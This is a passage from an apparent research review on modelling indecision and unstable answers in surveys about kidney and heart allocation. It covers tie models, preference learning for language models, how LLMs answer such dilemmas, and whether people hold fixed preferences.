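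But this doesn't work for every question. On the tenth, the undecided people's estimated split was 97 to 3, more lopsided than the 81 to 19 among those who named a patient. No value of q can produce that for a single person. The numbers are small, though, and the people who flipped may have had different values from those who didn't.

### Forty dilemmas per person

McElfresh and colleagues tested the models in a second study with two groups of 132 people each. Each person judged 40 random pairs of patients, who varied in age, drinking and number of dependents. One group could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, while the other had to choose. The team dropped 26 people from the first group because they never flipped the coin, which left 106.

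For each person, the team fitted every model to 20 answers and used it to predict the other 20. They compared the five indecision models with random answering, a standard logit (the model family that includes Bradley–Terry) and a small neural network. The table shows the share of people for whom each model predicted best. It also shows the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual answers, converted from the median log-likelihood on the 20 test answers.

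| Model | Best fit, coin allowed | Typical probability | Best fit, forced choice | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | 27% | 43% | 20% | 63% |
| Max-δ | 10% | 41% | 23% | 63% |
| Min-U | 8% | 41% | 1% | 57% |
| Max-U | 21% | 44% | 1% | 58% |
| Dom | 0% | 39% | 2% | 56% |
| Standard logit | 5% | 41% | 3% | 58% |
| Neural network | 28% | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Random answers | 1% | 33% | 5% | 50% |

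The paper is inconsistent about whether the ranking uses the 20 training answers or the 20 test answers. It must use the test answers, because the neural network typically gave the training answers a probability of 96%, so a ranking based on those would have put it first for nearly everyone.

The neural network was the best model for more people than any other model, but in the group that could choose to flip a coin, its typical performance was slightly worse than random. It had memorised the training answers and made very confident predictions. Such predictions score well for people who answer predictably, but log-likelihood heavily penalises confident mistakes. Even where the network predicts well, it doesn't explain why someone chose to flip the coin.

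For 66% of the people who could flip a coin, the best model was one of the five indecision models, and for only 5% it was the standard logit. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people can be indecisive even when the patients are not nearly equivalent. But with five indecision models and only one logit, an indecision model was more likely to come out ahead by luck. The typical margins over the logit in this group were also small, and Max-δ had no advantage.

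Min-δ and Max-δ may have outperformed the logit in the forced-choice group for a technical reason. The team limited every weight to between −1 and 1. In Min-δ and Max-δ, the scores for choosing A and choosing B differ by twice the gap between the patients' priority scores, while in a Bradley–Terry model such as the logit they differ by the gap itself. With the same limit on the weights, Min-δ and Max-δ can therefore describe people who are twice as decisive. If many people were more decisive than the logit could represent, Min-δ and Max-δ would outperform it whether or not they explained anyone's indecision.

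The results look much like this. Min-U and Max-U, which don't double the gap, did about as well as the logit in the forced-choice group, while Min-δ and Max-δ did as well as each other and better than the rest. Refitting the logit without the limit would settle the question.

### Why Max-δ fits anyone

McElfresh and colleagues were surprised that Max-δ did well, since it implies that people flip when one patient is much better. In the forced-choice group, the result needs no psychological explanation. If people redraw, Max-δ and Min-δ are the same model, so which ranks first for a given person is close to arbitrary. The 23% and 20% in the table are therefore weak evidence of why these people would have flipped.

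Max-δ fit best for 11 people in the group with a coin, but some of them may just have flipped rarely. The team allowed only non-negative thresholds in Min-δ and Max-δ. In Min-δ, when the patients are tied and the threshold is 0, all three scores are 0 and the chance of a flip is one in three. A higher threshold raises that chance, so Min-δ cannot describe someone who flips a coin on 1 in 10 close calls. Max-δ can, because a higher threshold makes flips rarer. With λ = 2, the chance is 6% on a tie and 20% when the gap is 0.8. Max-δ may therefore fit such a person best even if a large gap between the patients is never their reason for flipping.

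The results for Max-U are also puzzling, because it was the best model for 22 people who could choose to flip a coin but for only one who couldn't. The team suggests that some people may follow Max-U only when they can decline to choose, or that the model of forced answers may be wrong. Another possibility is that Max-U fits worse than the more decisive models when there are no coin flips to explain.

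### What twenty answers can support

None of the five models is the best fit for most people. This is partly expected, because the same person may have several reasons for declining to choose, and each model can represent only one pattern.

But 20 training answers are also too few to identify a person's reason with any confidence. Each indecision model has three weights and a threshold to estimate, and the model of forced answers also has q. If someone chooses to flip a coin 30% of the time, as people did on average in the first study, the estimate of the threshold depends mostly on about six answers.

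The differences between models are small too. In the group with a coin, the median log-likelihood per test answer was −0.85 for Min-δ and −0.90 for the logit. Over 20 answers, a gap of 0.05 adds up to 1, which makes the person's answers about 2.7 times as likely under Min-δ. A single surprising answer could reverse that. For example, an answer with a probability of 60% under the logit and 20% under Min-δ is three times as likely under the logit.

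The team's search for the best parameters adds some further uncertainty. For people who could flip a coin, the team tried 1,000 combinations of the four parameters, which is about as fine as trying five or six values of each. A model could do worse than another because none of the combinations tried was close to its best-fitting values.

Removing the 26 people who never flipped the coin makes sense for comparing explanations of flipping, but it makes the two groups harder to compare. About a fifth of the forced-choice group would presumably never have flipped it either, and they remained in the analysis. Nobody took the survey twice, so it is also unclear whether the model that best fits a person would still do so a week later.

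The evidence for how people weigh patients' features is stronger than the evidence for why they choose to flip a coin. Whichever model fitted best, people generally favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents. A designer may not need to know why people flip a coin to learn which features count in a patient's favour, but does need to know this to decide when to hold a lottery.

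### Models of a whole group

A policy usually has to reflect many people, so McElfresh and colleagues also modelled groups. Their simplest approach fits one indecision model to everyone's answers. Another, called VMixture, fits a separate model to each person and predicts each answer using the model of a person picked at random. A third divides the group into a few types, each with its own weights, threshold and form of indecision. It estimates how common each type is and picks a type at random for each answer.

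The models were tested in two situations. In the first, a panel of 20 people represents everyone, and the aim is to predict how the same people would answer new dilemmas. In the second, the answers of 100 people represent a whole population, so most of the test answers came from these people and from others whose answers were not used to train the model.

With 20 people and the option to flip a coin, the best predictors were a mixture of two types and a single Max-U model, which gave the actual answers a typical probability of 42%, compared with 21% for the neural network. With 100 people, the neural network had enough data to predict best, at 46%, compared with 42% for a single Min-δ model and 39% for the logit.

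The paper reports that mixtures did better than single models in the population setting. However, on the test answers from people who could choose to flip a coin, one Min-δ model for everybody did as well as either mixture of two types and better than VMixture, which reached 39%. VMixture's collection of personal models should capture real differences between people, but each model has errors because it is estimated from only 20 answers.

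All these models predict what a random member of the group would answer, which isn't the same as deciding what the group should do. Suppose that 30 of 100 stakeholders choose Patient A, 20 choose Patient B and 50 flip the coin. A machine that copied a random stakeholder each time would give the kidney to A in 55% of such cases. If the 50 regard the patients as equal, always choosing A seems better, since more people prefer A than B. But if the 50 want both patients to have an equal chance, a fair lottery has more support than either patient. If they follow Min-U and think that neither patient has a strong enough claim, they may want the hospital to look for a third patient.

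McElfresh and colleagues leave open how to combine answers when indecision has several meanings, and whether traditional voting methods are suitable. Among other things, they suggest asking people why they are undecided and checking whether the reasons match any of the models. A survey could ask this after each coin flip, though having to explain a flip might make people flip less often.

### Older formulas for ties

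Statisticians had modelled ties long before anyone applied the idea to kidneys. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe the two best-known extensions of Bradley–Terry. In the one by Rao and Kupper (1967), a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold, α. If d is the difference between the two priority scores, then

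P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − α))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + α))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With d = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the chances are 57% for A, 21% for B and 21% for a tie.

Davidson (1970) instead required that allowing ties should leave the odds between the two options unchanged. Davidson's formula is

P(tie) = ν / (ν + e^(d/2) + e^−(d/2))

where a higher ν makes ties more common. If ν is e^λ and the priority scores are twice as large, this is exactly Min-δ. The indecision model that was most often the best in the kidney study with a coin is therefore a tie model from 1970.

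When people can choose to flip a coin, both patients lose the same proportion of their votes under Davidson's formula, but the less favoured patient loses a larger proportion under Rao and Kupper's. In the first kidney study, the less favoured patients' share of the votes for a patient fell from 16.6% without the coin option to 11.3% with it, which seems to fit Rao and Kupper's formula better. But those totals pool 15 questions, and people flip the coin more often on close questions, so the share could fall under Davidson's formula too.

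Chen and colleagues built both formulas into direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model directly on pairwise comparisons. Developers often discard tied pairs before this kind of training. In experiments on translation and summarising, adding near-tied pairs as if one option had clearly won made the results worse. Adding them as ties, with either formula, avoided this decline. The team picked the near-ties automatically, using quality scores or a trained model, so the experiments show how to train on pairs labelled as ties but not what people mean when they call two options tied.

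Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what goes wrong when people who see a tie have to choose. They assume that people follow Rao and Kupper's model and, when forced, pick at random. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those answers then underestimates every difference between the options, however much data there is. If d is the true difference and θ = e^α, the learned difference is

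d + ln( (2θ + (1 + θ²) e^−d) / (1 + θ² + 2θ e^−d) )

For someone who declares a tie on half of the evenly matched pairs, θ is 3. A true difference of 1 then shrinks to 0.77, and a difference of 3 to 2.54. The reduction never exceeds ln(10/6), about 0.51, so smaller differences shrink proportionally more.

If undecided respondents to a kidney survey picked at random, the weights fitted to their answers would be too small in the same way. The undecided people in the first kidney study seem to have leaned towards the patients most respondents favoured, so the bias is probably smaller than this formula implies. Liu and colleagues also propose a correction, but they had no human data with ties and tested it on labels from language models instead.

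### Do ties mean that the options are close?

Both tie formulas make ties most likely when the options are equally good. Websites that compare chatbots have produced far more data on ties than the kidney studies. Users see two anonymous answers to their question and pick the better one or declare a draw. The site usually treats a draw as evidence that the two chatbots are equally good, and moves their ratings closer together.

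Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three datasets with about 160,000 comparisons in total, of which 30–40% were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results by 0.5–3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the predictions still had to include draws. Leaving out the same number of results at random made no difference.

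Draws depended more on the question than on the chatbots. They were 37% more likely on questions that a language model rated very easy than on other questions, and 35% more likely on those it rated highly objective. The difference between the two chatbots' ratings hardly affected the chance of a draw. Both answers to an easy question are probably good enough, which is closer to Max-U than to Min-δ.

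*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, the tie rate was higher when the votes were more evenly split, with a correlation of −0.575. Both results can be true, because the correlation compares averages for whole pairs of chatbots, which hide most of the variation between questions, while Tang and colleagues looked at individual comparisons. How evenly the votes split may explain why one pair of chatbots draws more often than another, but explain little about why a particular user declared a draw.

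This is a reason to look at individual dilemmas in kidney surveys as well as averages. Flipping a coin between two patients also differs from calling two chatbot answers equally good, because it leaves one patient to die, while the person rating the chatbot answers loses nothing by declaring a tie.

### Separating conflict from indifference

A tie can also hide strong reasons on both sides. According to *EditReward* (2025), which presents a model that scores edited images, a tie in overall quality often means that each image is better in a different respect. The method therefore turns a suitable tie into two training examples, each with a different image as the winner. Training became smoother and the results improved more steadily.

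In kidney allocation, this would turn a coin flip into one vote for each patient. In a Bradley–Terry model with a single priority score per patient, that has the same effect as two half-votes and only moves the scores closer together. The model retains the information about the conflict only if it separately represents each respect in which the patients are compared.

Flanigan and Si build the distinction between conflict and indifference into their model. They define conflict as a case where a lot is at stake morally but neither side clearly wins. Their example is a participant in earlier kidney research who had to choose between a patient with one dependent who would gain 10 years of life and a patient with no dependents who would gain 20. They argue that a forced answer in such a case looks like a decisive judgment, although the person never endorsed it as one. They also ask whether a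 model could learn people's values from fewer questions if people could report conflict and indifference, or just indecision in general. Their definitions can apply to whole rules as well as to single cases.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forcing a rational person to choose between incomparable options can also make them look less than rational. Their answers may vary or contradict one another even though their values are coherent.

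The most detailed model of this kind comes from Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. They allow four answers: A is better, B is better, the two are equivalent, or the two are incomparable. Each option has a separate score on every objective, such as years of life or benefit to the family. As in the kidney models, each answer gets a response score, and a higher score makes the answer more likely:

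- A is better: half the sum of A's advantages over B
- B is better: the same number with the opposite sign
- equivalent: a constant, α
- incomparable: β + γ × the spread of A's advantages across the objectives

The spread is 0 if A is ahead on every objective by the same amount, or behind on every objective by the same amount. It is large if A is far ahead on one objective and far behind on another. The table shows the chances for two objectives with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1.

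| Patient A compared with Patient B | A is better | B is better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same on both objectives | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| Ahead by 2 on one, behind by 2 on the other | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| Ahead by 2 on both | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |

In the first two rows, the advantages add up to zero, so a Bradley–Terry model would predict 50% for each patient. This model instead predicts mostly "equivalent" answers for the first pair and mostly "incomparable" answers for the second. If there is only one objective and nobody can answer "incomparable", it becomes Davidson's model, which is the same as Min-δ. It also resembles Dom, except that Dom uses only a patient's worst feature, while the spread depends on all of them.

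Dom's poor results in the kidney study aren't strong evidence against this approach. Dom requires one patient to be ahead on every feature, and random patients often match on at least one. For a respondent who favours younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependents, one patient is strictly ahead on all three features in only about 13% of the study's random pairs. With a positive threshold and no random error, Dom predicts that such a person would flip a coin in at least 87% of the dilemmas, but few people are undecided that often.

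Drago and colleagues prove some limits to what their model can learn. With two or more objectives, fitting any model that treats the four answers sensibly is not a convex problem, so a computer may settle on weights that aren't the best ones. The answers always reveal an option's total score, but not always the objectives behind it. With two objectives, the answers don't show which is which or, unless γ is known, how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers equally well. A kidney survey could avoid this ambiguity by tying each objective to one visible feature, though the features may not be what people ultimately care about. For example, someone may count both dependents and age because they affect how many years of family life the transplant would save.

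The model also covers only conflict between objectives. Drago and colleagues exclude cases where people call two options incomparable because the question is ambiguous or lacks information, although some of the people interviewed about kidneys wanted to know more about the patients. They illustrate the model in a simulated grid world and don't fit it to human answers. The existing kidney data could not fully test the model, because people used the same coin button for "equivalent" and "incomparable".

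## What happens to AI systems trained on such answers, and what can designers do?

Designers fit models to people's answers to predict what those people would say about new cases. Inconsistent answers limit how well any model can do this. How much this limit matters depends on whether the system is meant to follow one person or a group.

### People who waver are harder to predict

Keswani and colleagues measured the effect on the 404 people in their large kidney study. For each person, they trained two small neural networks on 80% of the answers and tested them on the other 20%. One was a neural version of the Bradley–Terry model, which computes each patient's priority score without assuming a weighted sum, and the other predicted the choice directly. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together and tested it on the other half.

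With the neural Bradley–Terry model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both measures. For people who were unstable on only one measure, it was about 5 points higher than for the stable group. With GPT-2, the gap between people who were unstable on both measures and those who were stable on both was only 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the personal networks in every group. A single model for everyone probably can't learn what sets one person apart, so it does poorly even with stable people.

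Part of the gap arises because the team grouped people by how consistent their answers were, and inconsistent answers are by definition hard to predict.

Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, tried to improve predictions by including each person's stability as an input. They trained models with and without this input on pooled answers about which patient should get a kidney, from up to ten sessions per person. Accuracy was 87–92% without it, and adding it changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because knowing that someone is erratic doesn't reveal which patient they will choose. It should improve a model's confidence estimates, but accuracy measures only how often the most likely answer was right.

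### Outdated models and unavoidable errors

If someone gives the kidney to Patient A 80% of the time, the best prediction is Patient A, and it will be wrong 20% of the time. More data cannot lower that figure. If the person later changes their mind and chooses Patient A only 30% of the time, the old model still predicts Patient A and is now wrong 70% of the time. A retrained model would predict Patient B and be wrong 30% of the time, so 40 of the 70 percentage points come from using an outdated model and the other 30 are unavoidable.

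A model's prediction errors should grow over time if the model is becoming outdated, but not if people are just wavering at a steady rate. To check this, Keswani and colleagues trained a neural Bradley–Terry model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors grew significantly in three of the four tests. In the fourth, which used models trained on the second session, the growth was just short of significance (p = 0.06).

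The growth was small, however. In the team's regression, models of these people trained on the first session had an error rate about 4 percentage points higher on the 240th later dilemma than on the 10th. For people who were stable on both measures, the increase was about 2 points. The gap between the two groups was already 10–12 points at the start, so outdated models explain little of it. The rest of the gap may be unavoidable, or 60 noisy answers may be too few to train a good model.

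Even the growth may not reflect changing values. Models trained on the fourth session could be tested only on the fifth, yet their errors for the unstable group rose by about 4 points between the 10th and 60th dilemmas. Because this rise occurred within a single 22-minute session, tiredness is a likelier cause than a change in values. The significance tests also overstate the certainty, because the batches of ten dilemmas used in the regression must overlap. The regression has 6,117 observations, but all 404 participants would fill only 2,424 separate batches in one session.

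Researchers could separate the two kinds of error more cleanly by training one model on answers from an early session and another on answers from a recent one, then testing both on the same later answers. Only the difference in their errors could come from the early model being outdated.

### Language models rarely flip the coin

Some designers may ask a general-purpose language model to decide instead of using personal models. Dickerson and colleagues gave kidney dilemmas from McElfresh and colleagues' survey to nine such language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the results describe an earlier generation.

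The team put the same 14 dilemmas to each model 60 times. When required to choose a patient, people went against the majority in 17% of answers, while the models departed from their own usual choice in only 0.2–6%, depending on the model. When allowed to flip a coin instead, all the models did so far less often than people, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which flipped most often.

The researchers suspected that the wording might be to blame, so they replaced the coin flip with other ways of declining to choose: saying that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that the patients are too similar, or that the model needs more information. The models rarely chose any of these. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did make GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 choose the coin almost every time. But at that setting they often produced gibberish, so the coin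 flips are poor evidence of hesitation.

A model that gives the same answer to a prompt 60 times can still change its preference when the order of presentation changes. When the team described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred a different patient in 5 of the 14 dilemmas. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preference in 6 of the 14 when the dilemmas came in a different order. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its preference in these tests. A designer who only repeats one fixed prompt would therefore overestimate how stable a model's choices are.

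The models agreed with people on easy dilemmas. But on several of the contested dilemmas from Boerstler and colleagues, most models favoured the patient most people had not chosen. A doctor who saw only these models' answers would not know that people were divided, or that most of them favoured the other patient.

### Fine-tuning teaches models to flip, but not when

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on the answers from the second kidney study by McElfresh and colleagues, in which each person judged 40 pairs. They trained the models on each person's first 30 answers and tested them on the last 10, separately for the forced-choice group and the group that could flip a coin. For comparison, they trained a small neural network and a decision tree on the same data.

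| Model | Two possible answers, before | After | Three possible answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Small neural network | – | 77% | – | 67% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

The best language model ended up about level with the two much simpler methods. Before fine-tuning, none of the four language models flipped the coin, so they missed every flip people made. After fine-tuning they flipped often, but more than 60% of their flips fell where the person had chosen a patient, and they still missed more than 75% of people's flips. They may have placed their flips little better than chance. If people flipped in about 30% of answers, as they did in the first study by McElfresh and colleagues, a model flipping at random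 would put about 70% of its flips where the person had chosen a patient.

Part of the difficulty is that the prompts described the patients but not the respondent. Some people flipped often, while 26 of the 132 who had the option never did, and a model can't distinguish between them without information about the respondent. When the team trained a separate small network on 20 answers from each person, it predicted 76% of that person's other 20 three-way answers. Language models given the same 20 answers in their prompt reached 54% at best.

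A newer test also found no advantage for language models. Zilberstein and colleagues surveyed 26 people about the results of a heart transplant system. Participants could answer that a comparison was too close to call, and 13 of them also explained some of their answers in writing. The team gave these answers and explanations to GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-6-luna and Mistral 7B and had each model predict ten more answers per person. A weighted sum fitted to each person's answers was right 82.3% of the time. The best language model was right 79.2% of the time, and only after the team had also given it the fitted weights.

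That difference is 107 correct predictions against 103, out of 130, which is too small to show that the language model was worse. It does suggest that the explanations added little. The team did not report how often the newer models called a tie, so we can't tell from their results whether these models still avoid doing so.

### When errors cancel in a group and when they do not

A policy for a whole population doesn't need to predict each person's choice, so designers may hope that individual errors cancel out, but that depends on who makes them. In an imaginary survey of a very large group, 60% really prefer Patient A and 40% prefer Patient B, but some people choose the other patient when they answer.

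| Situation | A's supporters who answer B | B's supporters who answer A | Recorded vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wavers | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Everyone wavers equally | 15% | 15% | 57% |
| A's supporters waver more | 30% | 5% | 44% |
| The form of the question favours B | 20% | 0% | 48% |

Equal wavering leaves the winner unchanged but shrinks Patient A's lead from 20 points to 14. Surveying more people would make the 57% more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 60%. In the last two rows, Patient B wins although most people prefer Patient A. Unequal wavering could occur if Patient A has several modest advantages and Patient B has a single striking one, because people who weigh many features give less stable answers.

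Averaging fitted weights also gives steady respondents more influence than erratic ones. Suppose one steady respondent has a Bradley–Terry weight of 0.5 per dependent, while two erratic ones have weights of only −0.1 each, partly because they answer haphazardly. The average is 0.1, so the policy favours patients with dependents although two of the three respondents lean the other way. Zilberstein and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each person's weights to add up to 1 before averaging. This gives everyone equal influence, including people who answered almost at random.

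Averaging people's answers also hides disagreement. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, proposed learning a distribution of preferences from people's answers and drawing from it repeatedly while matching patients with donors, so that minority views influence some of the matches. But if part of the variation in the answers comes from individuals wavering, the method will reproduce that wavering in decisions about who receives a kidney.

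Errors in the weights don't always matter much. In the heart study, years of life gained had an average weight of 0.37, and five other goals shared the rest. In a simulation with records from 2019, a policy optimised for all six goals achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, while the current US policy achieved 66%. A simple policy that gave each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years achieved 92%. Since the simple policy did nearly as well as the optimised one, moderate errors in the other five weights would probably have lowered the score only slightly. Such errors could matter much more to two similar patients competing for one organ.

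### Surveys that allow for inconsistent answers

An adaptive survey chooses each question based on the earlier answers, so it needs fewer questions. In the simplest version, a computer starts with every possible set of weights and, after each answer, discards the sets that contradict it. One careless click can therefore permanently eliminate the person's true weights.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested a method with a budget for inconsistency. If a set of weights puts policy A ahead of policy B by 0.1 but the person chooses B, the method charges that set 0.1 instead of discarding it. It discards the set only when the total charge exceeds the budget. With the team's settings, the budget after k questions is

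budget = 0.18 × √k

or 0.18 after one question and 0.57 after ten. People can also say that they are indifferent, in which case the method charges each set of weights for any gap it implies between the policies.

The team asked 193 people to compare policies for allocating critical care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones. They then chose between two policies the method recommended, one based on their adaptive answers and the other on their random answers. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 favoured the policy based on their adaptive answers and 61 favoured the other, a gap of 21 percentage points.

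The adaptive questions therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't show that the budget did, because the method used the budget for both sets of answers. People also made the final choice only once, a few minutes after the other questions, so we don't know whether they would have favoured the same policy a week later.

Zilberstein and colleagues use a similar margin of error in their survey, which needed about 40 questions per person. On later questions where participants stated a preference, the fitted weights predicted the answer 80% of the time. In simulations with noisy answers, the method's weights had 30% less error than those from another method that needs about as few questions. But the simulated respondents made mistakes only when the two options were nearly equal in value, while real people can get any question wrong by misreading the screen.

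Adaptive questions can also backfire. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues compared them with random questions, using artificial respondents whose true weights were known. The table describes the better of two adaptive methods, which picks the question where the predictions of the models that still seem plausible differ most.

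| Artificial respondent | Adaptive questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights, noisy answers | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Weights that vary from question to question | Better only if the variation is small |
| One change of weights, 5 features | Usually better within about 20 questions of the change |
| One change of weights after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
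| A rule very different from a weighted sum | About the same |

After a person's weights change, an adaptive method keeps choosing questions that suit the old weights, whereas random questions don't depend on earlier answers. The simulations went up to 50 questions. The adaptive methods would eventually recover in a longer survey, but the main reason to use them is to ask fewer questions.

Order effects are also a problem, because a designer cannot shuffle questions that depend on one another. Johnston and colleagues found no clear difference between people who answered the adaptive questions first and those who answered the random ones first, but one adaptive question could still affect how people answer the next.

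### Matching the remedy to the kind of change

Each remedy works for some causes of changed answers and can do harm with others.

Repeating questions helps if people have a usual answer but sometimes depart from it. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it 95% of the time. Repeats also show how accurate a model could be on those dilemmas. But they take up space that new dilemmas could fill, and they cannot reveal a usual answer if the person doesn't have one. If the person has changed their mind, the majority answer may be their old view.

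Letting people abstain helps if they change their answers because they must choose between patients they cannot rank. How often people abstain varies greatly between surveys. They chose to flip a coin in 30% of answers in the first kidney study by McElfresh and colleagues, but chose "indifferent" on 9% of the COVID-19 questions and "too close to call" on 12 of the 260 follow-up questions about hearts. The surveys differed in many ways, so a designer cannot assume that one survey's rate will hold in another. The system also needs a rule for what happens after an abstention. Dickerson and colleagues recommend recording such cases for review and showing users several plausible recommendations with their frequencies.

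Giving recent answers more weight makes sense if people's views have changed. For example, if someone completes five sessions, each counting half as much as the next, and adopts a new rule after the third, the answers that follow the new rule get 77% of the total weight, compared with 40% under equal weighting. But if their values never changed, the extra weight on recent answers increases the random error in the fitted weights by about a third. Favoring recent answers could also be a mistake if people grew tired and began to rely on a single feature, because their earlier answers would then be the more careful ones. Discarding the first few answers is a milder version that suits people who were still learning the task at the start.

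Training that tolerates noise makes the opposite assumption, that changed answers are mistakes. A simple version supposes that people click on the wrong patient with a fixed probability ε. If P is the chance that they really prefer Patient A, the chance of recording A is

(1 − ε) × P + ε × (1 − P)

With an error rate (ε) of 10%, a 95% preference for Patient A produces A in 86% of answers. Allowing for these errors in a model keeps a few stray clicks from making a strong preference look weak. But a fixed error rate fits the kidney data badly, since people in the study by Boerstler and colleagues departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time on easy dilemmas but roughly 10–18% on contested ones. The method could also count a considered change of mind as a series of errors.

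A designer therefore needs to know why an answer changed. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone rarely reveal this, so they recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Reasons may be useful even if they don't improve predictions. For example, someone might say they misread the number of dependents, which is a reason to ignore their earlier answer, or that they had not thought about dependents before, which is a reason to trust their later one.

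However, the people who explain their answers may not be the ones whose answers most need explaining. In the heart study, the fitted weights predicted 82% of follow-up answers from people who wrote explanations but only about 69% from those who didn't. A survey could ask for a reason only when someone answers a repeated question differently, which would take less effort and focus on the answers that most need explaining.

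Showing people their contradictions works only if they recognise a mistake and want to correct it. Keswani and colleagues suggest doing this for people who seem to follow a constant, complex rule but whose answers still vary. But in the experiment on morally equivalent cases, many people kept their contradictory answers after seeing them. Others may change an answer only to appear consistent. Researchers could reduce that pressure by showing the two answers without revealing which came first. They could then repeat the dilemma a week later to see whether the revised answer lasts.

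## Do unstable answers show that there is no fixed preference to learn?

The remedies for unstable answers mostly assume that the respondent has a settled view of which patient should get the kidney, which a designer can try to infer from noisy answers. If the respondent has no such view, a better survey will not find one, and the fitted weights only describe how that person reacted to the questions asked.

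The simplest argument that many people have no settled view goes like this:

1. Someone with a fixed preference between two patients would choose the same patient every time.
2. Many people choose a different patient when the same dilemma comes back.
3. So many people have no fixed preference between the two patients.

The retests leave little doubt that people's answers change. But a fixed preference does not guarantee the same answer each time, because someone whose weights never change will still switch on close calls if each choice includes some random error. Even if unstable answers did show that a person has no fixed preference between two evenly matched patients, that person could still be certain that a patient who would gain 20 years should come before one who would gain a month.

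Stable answers don't prove that there is a fixed preference either. Someone can give the same answer every time they see one form of a question, and still contradict that answer every time they see another form.

Counting changed answers therefore does little to show whether people have a fixed preference. Looking at when answers change and in which direction is more informative, because different accounts of what a preference is lead to different expectations about both.

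### Four accounts of a changed answer

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a review of research on how people choose, mostly supports the view that people construct their values while answering. It opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used to separate this view from two others. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which stands for the view that people have values and report them with some error. The second calls them as they are, which stands for the view that people know their values directly. The third, who represents the constructed view, insists that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

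In *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic ask whether people sometimes construct their preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. A respondent who does this has no stored ranking of kidney patients and puts one together from the features they notice, the wording and the cases they have just seen.

The economist Charles Plott named a rival view the "discovered preference hypothesis" in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. On this view, people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) take a middle position in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, arguing that consumers construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them and develop stable ones with experience.

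Finally, a preference may be incomplete. The person ranks some patients but not others, perhaps because the considerations on each side conflict and the person has no way to weigh them against each other.

| Account | When answers change | Effect of practice | Effect of the form of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference plus noise | Mostly on close calls | None, unless people become more careful | None on average |
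| Constructed while answering | When the available cues change | Not necessarily any | Shifts many people the same way |
| Discovered through practice | Mostly early on | Answers settle and stay settled | Shrinks with experience |
| Incomplete or in conflict | When strong considerations oppose each other | None, unless the person resolves the conflict | Large if people can decline to choose |

### What the evidence can separate

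The best-established finding about kidney dilemmas is that people waver most when the options' fitted scores are close. This doesn't favour any of these accounts. Noise matters most on close calls, but that is also where a passing cue can tip a constructed preference, where a beginner has most to learn and where conflicting considerations are most likely to balance.

Changing the form of a question is more revealing. Slovic describes an experiment he ran with Lichtenstein on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each.

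| | Chance of winning | Win | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips | +9 chips |

People chose the two bets about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had a fixed preference and made only random errors, at least half should have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. The usual explanation is that pricing a bet draws attention to the amount to be won, while choosing between bets draws attention to the odds.

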